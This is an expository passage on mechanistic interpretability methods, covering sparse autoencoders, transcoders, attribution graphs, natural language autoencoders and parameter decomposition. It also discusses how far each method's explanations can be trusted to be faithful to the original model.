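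In many settings, SAEs trained on the random models had reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models, and a language model could describe their features about as well. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the description scores for the random and trained versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. At smaller sizes, the random models did worse relative to the trained ones. Loss recovered was uninformative here because a random model predicts the next word badly with or without the reconstruction.

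The input text may explain the similarity. Any particular word appears rarely, so a list of the words present is already sparse. If the activations are x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with ReLU neurons can make their inputs look sparser.

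The models did differ in how many words their later-layer features responded to. In the trained models, these features responded to a wider range of words, whereas in the random ones they still responded to one or a few. So an SAE feature may be easy to describe because it detects a particular word, and such a feature can exist even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. Their result applies to average scores, and a particular feature from a trained model could still pass a test that no feature from a random model would.

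### From activations to computation

Even a correct list of features in an activation doesn't explain how the model computed them. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, again through a small number of active features. Each feature then represents a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. The numbers from Korznikov and colleagues may not apply to transcoders, which they did not test.

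Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^{ℓ′} contains the feature activations at layer ℓ′, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

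They trained such transcoders on a research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder for all the MLPs and call the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because they included only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer, since each layer receives inputs altered by earlier reconstructions.

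### Attribution graphs and error nodes

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values and add each layer's reconstruction error back in as a constant. The activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly. The match would be just as exact with a transcoder that explained nothing, so it is not evidence for the explanation.

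An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. If a source feature has activation a and a connection of weight w to a later feature, the arrow between them has strength aw. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the transcoder accounts for the error.

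Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. Suppose a token activates feature A, which activates feature B, which raises a logit, and that A, B and the logit each get 20% of their input from errors. Completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 51%.

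For one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features have 0.78 and 0.37. Each step is about as well explained in both, so the large difference in replacement scores may come mainly from path length. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. As a rough check, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, close to the actual scores.

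The scores can also understate the importance of an error, because they compare the sizes of inputs and ignore their signs. If a feature receives +10 and −9.5 from other features and +0.5 from an error, the error makes up only 2.5% of the total size. But removing the error would halve the net input, from 1 to 0.5.

For readability, Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine tenths of a graph's nodes, which typically causes a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. In one case this left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A graph can also fail entirely. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

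Freezing the attention patterns leaves a gap in the explanation that neither score measures. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the main step in an induction head. For a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly leaves out how the model recognised the right option.

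### Testing a graph on the original network

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graph by intervening on the original model. They change a feature's activation, work out how this would change the MLP outputs, and insert the changed outputs into the original model. They then check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

In the addition 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the features for a sum near 92 mostly unaffected. This supports the claim that the paths are separate. It is less clear why the new last digit was 8. An 8 would fit 9 + 9, but then suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, to fit 6 +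 6, and it gave 91.

The graph also includes features for particular combinations of digits, such as 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs some intermediate step like this. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a function of the first number plus a function of the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for the first two sums, it must be active for at least one of the others, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The same argument applies to the model's neurons, so the model must use intermediate steps too, but it may not divide them up as the transcoder does.

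Some of the graph's predictions are almost guaranteed to succeed because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of feature A on feature B follows from fixed weights in the transcoder and the original model. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, the informative test is whether changing A changes C. Ameisen and colleagues often reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, and intervene on the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 and a feature supplies 1 of this. Removing the feature leaves a lead of 0.5, but reversing it gives −0.5 and changes the answer. Reversal shows that the feature can influence the answer, but may make it look necessary when it isn't.

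They also measured how well the graphs predict effects in general. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. In a separate test, they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. The two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the agreement fell considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting the direction of these responses and clearly worse at predicting their size.

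### When the explanation describes a surrogate

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an attribution graph first explains the replacement model, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. As with the modular addition networks, matching outputs cannot establish that faithfulness. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement to a model organism in biology, where researchers study a convenient species and have to justify applying the results to another.

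Šekrst and Geld take one intervention by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) as the best available standard. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped these features for ones representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The new answer came from the original model, so a replacement model that misrepresented the computation would probably have predicted the wrong result. Šekrst and Geld conclude that such interventions reduce the problem but don't remove it, since the features still belong to the transcoder.

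Their main target is the natural language autoencoder, a newer method that rebuilds activations from English text. One copy of the model describes an activation in a few phrases, and another copy tries to recover the activation from the description. For three Claude models, this recovers about 60% to 80% of the variance. But if the first copy always wrote "cat" for activations about dogs and "dog" for those about cats, and the second copy learned to reverse the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good even though those descriptions were wrong. Training makes such a code less likely because it begins with summaries of the text and discourages the first copy from drifting away from their style, but the reconstruction score would not detect the code if it arose.

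A transcoder can have the same kind of mismatch. For example, an MLP might compute the absolute values of two inputs, using a pair of ReLU neurons for each. In the training data, one input is +1 or −1 and the other is 0, except that (1, 1) also occurs often. Two neurons are active on (1, 1), but a transcoder can reproduce every training output with one active feature at a time.

| Transcoder feature | Training input that activates it | Output |
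|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(2x₂ − x₁ − 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| ReLU(−x₁) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(−x₂) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The last feature has memorised a common input instead of computing two absolute values, and the sparsity penalty favours this. The transcoder's output differs from the MLP's only on other inputs. For (1, −1), the MLP outputs (1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (2, 1).

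An ordinary transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's, but a cross-layer transcoder has more freedom. Suppose the first layer of a network computes "x and y", and the second combines the result with z to compute "x and y and z". When all three inputs are on, ordinary transcoders need one active feature in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single first-layer feature, ReLU(x + y + z − 2), that writes the right value to both layers. A second feature, ReLU(x + y − z − 1), handles the case where only x and y are on. The graph then has no arrow from the first layer's result to the second's, but in the original network, setting the first result to zero would also switch off the second.

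*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this failure in a toy model with logical inputs, where the transcoders rewrite multi-step circuits as sums of single-step ones. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produce a chain where features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthen each other. The cross-layer version collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model contains the loop, the graph leaves it out. The shorter paths that raise the replacement score can therefore come from omitting steps of the computation.

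### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a surrogate of this kind by dividing the network's own weights into components. Braun and colleagues introduced a version based on attribution in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed it the same year with stochastic parameter decomposition. The later method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

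and trains the sum to equal the original weights. Each component reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. With all components in place, the network is the original one, so there is no large residual like the one an SAE leaves. The explanation lies in the further claim that only a few components matter for any given input.

For each component and input, a small trained network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by

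$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each component. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be removed wholly, partly or not at all. The training loss penalises differences between the altered network's output and the original's, and a second penalty keeps the importances low. The explanation therefore has to survive many different removals of the parts it calls unimportant.

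A test that uses a single fixed ablation is easier to pass. Suppose an explanation wrongly gives two components an importance of 0. In one network, they add 5 and −5 to an output of 1, so removing both leaves the output at 1. In another, the output is the larger of the two components' contributions, which are both 1, so removing only one of them also leaves the output at 1.

| Components kept | Output with a cancelling pair | Output with a backup pair |
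|---|---|---|
| Both (original) | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first | 6 | 1 |
| Only the second | −4 | 1 |
| Random fraction of each | Typical error of 2.0 | Typical error of 0.4 |

Removing both components at once doesn't show that one cancels the other (erasure), and if one can back up the other, removing them one at a time hides it. Removing a random fraction of each reveals both mistakes. Erasure and backup also made ablations of attention heads hard to interpret.

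Random removal can miss a rare combination. If 20 components can compensate for one another and the output changes only when less than a tenth of each remains, random fractions will produce this about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A worst-case test would search for the values of r that change the output most, and could find this combination. But like a compact proof, it may reject a useful explanation because of small effects that normally cancel. As in other ablation tests, an explanation could also fail because removal gives later layers artificial inputs.

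Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method identifies the known mechanisms of toy networks better than the earlier version, is less sensitive to its settings, and can handle slightly larger networks. Ameisen and colleagues describe initial success for the attribution-based version in small-scale settings. In the toy networks, researchers could compare the components with the mechanisms they expected to find. In a language model, they would have to judge a decomposition by whether removing components preserves the output and by how few components it needs, and more than one decomposition could do well on both.
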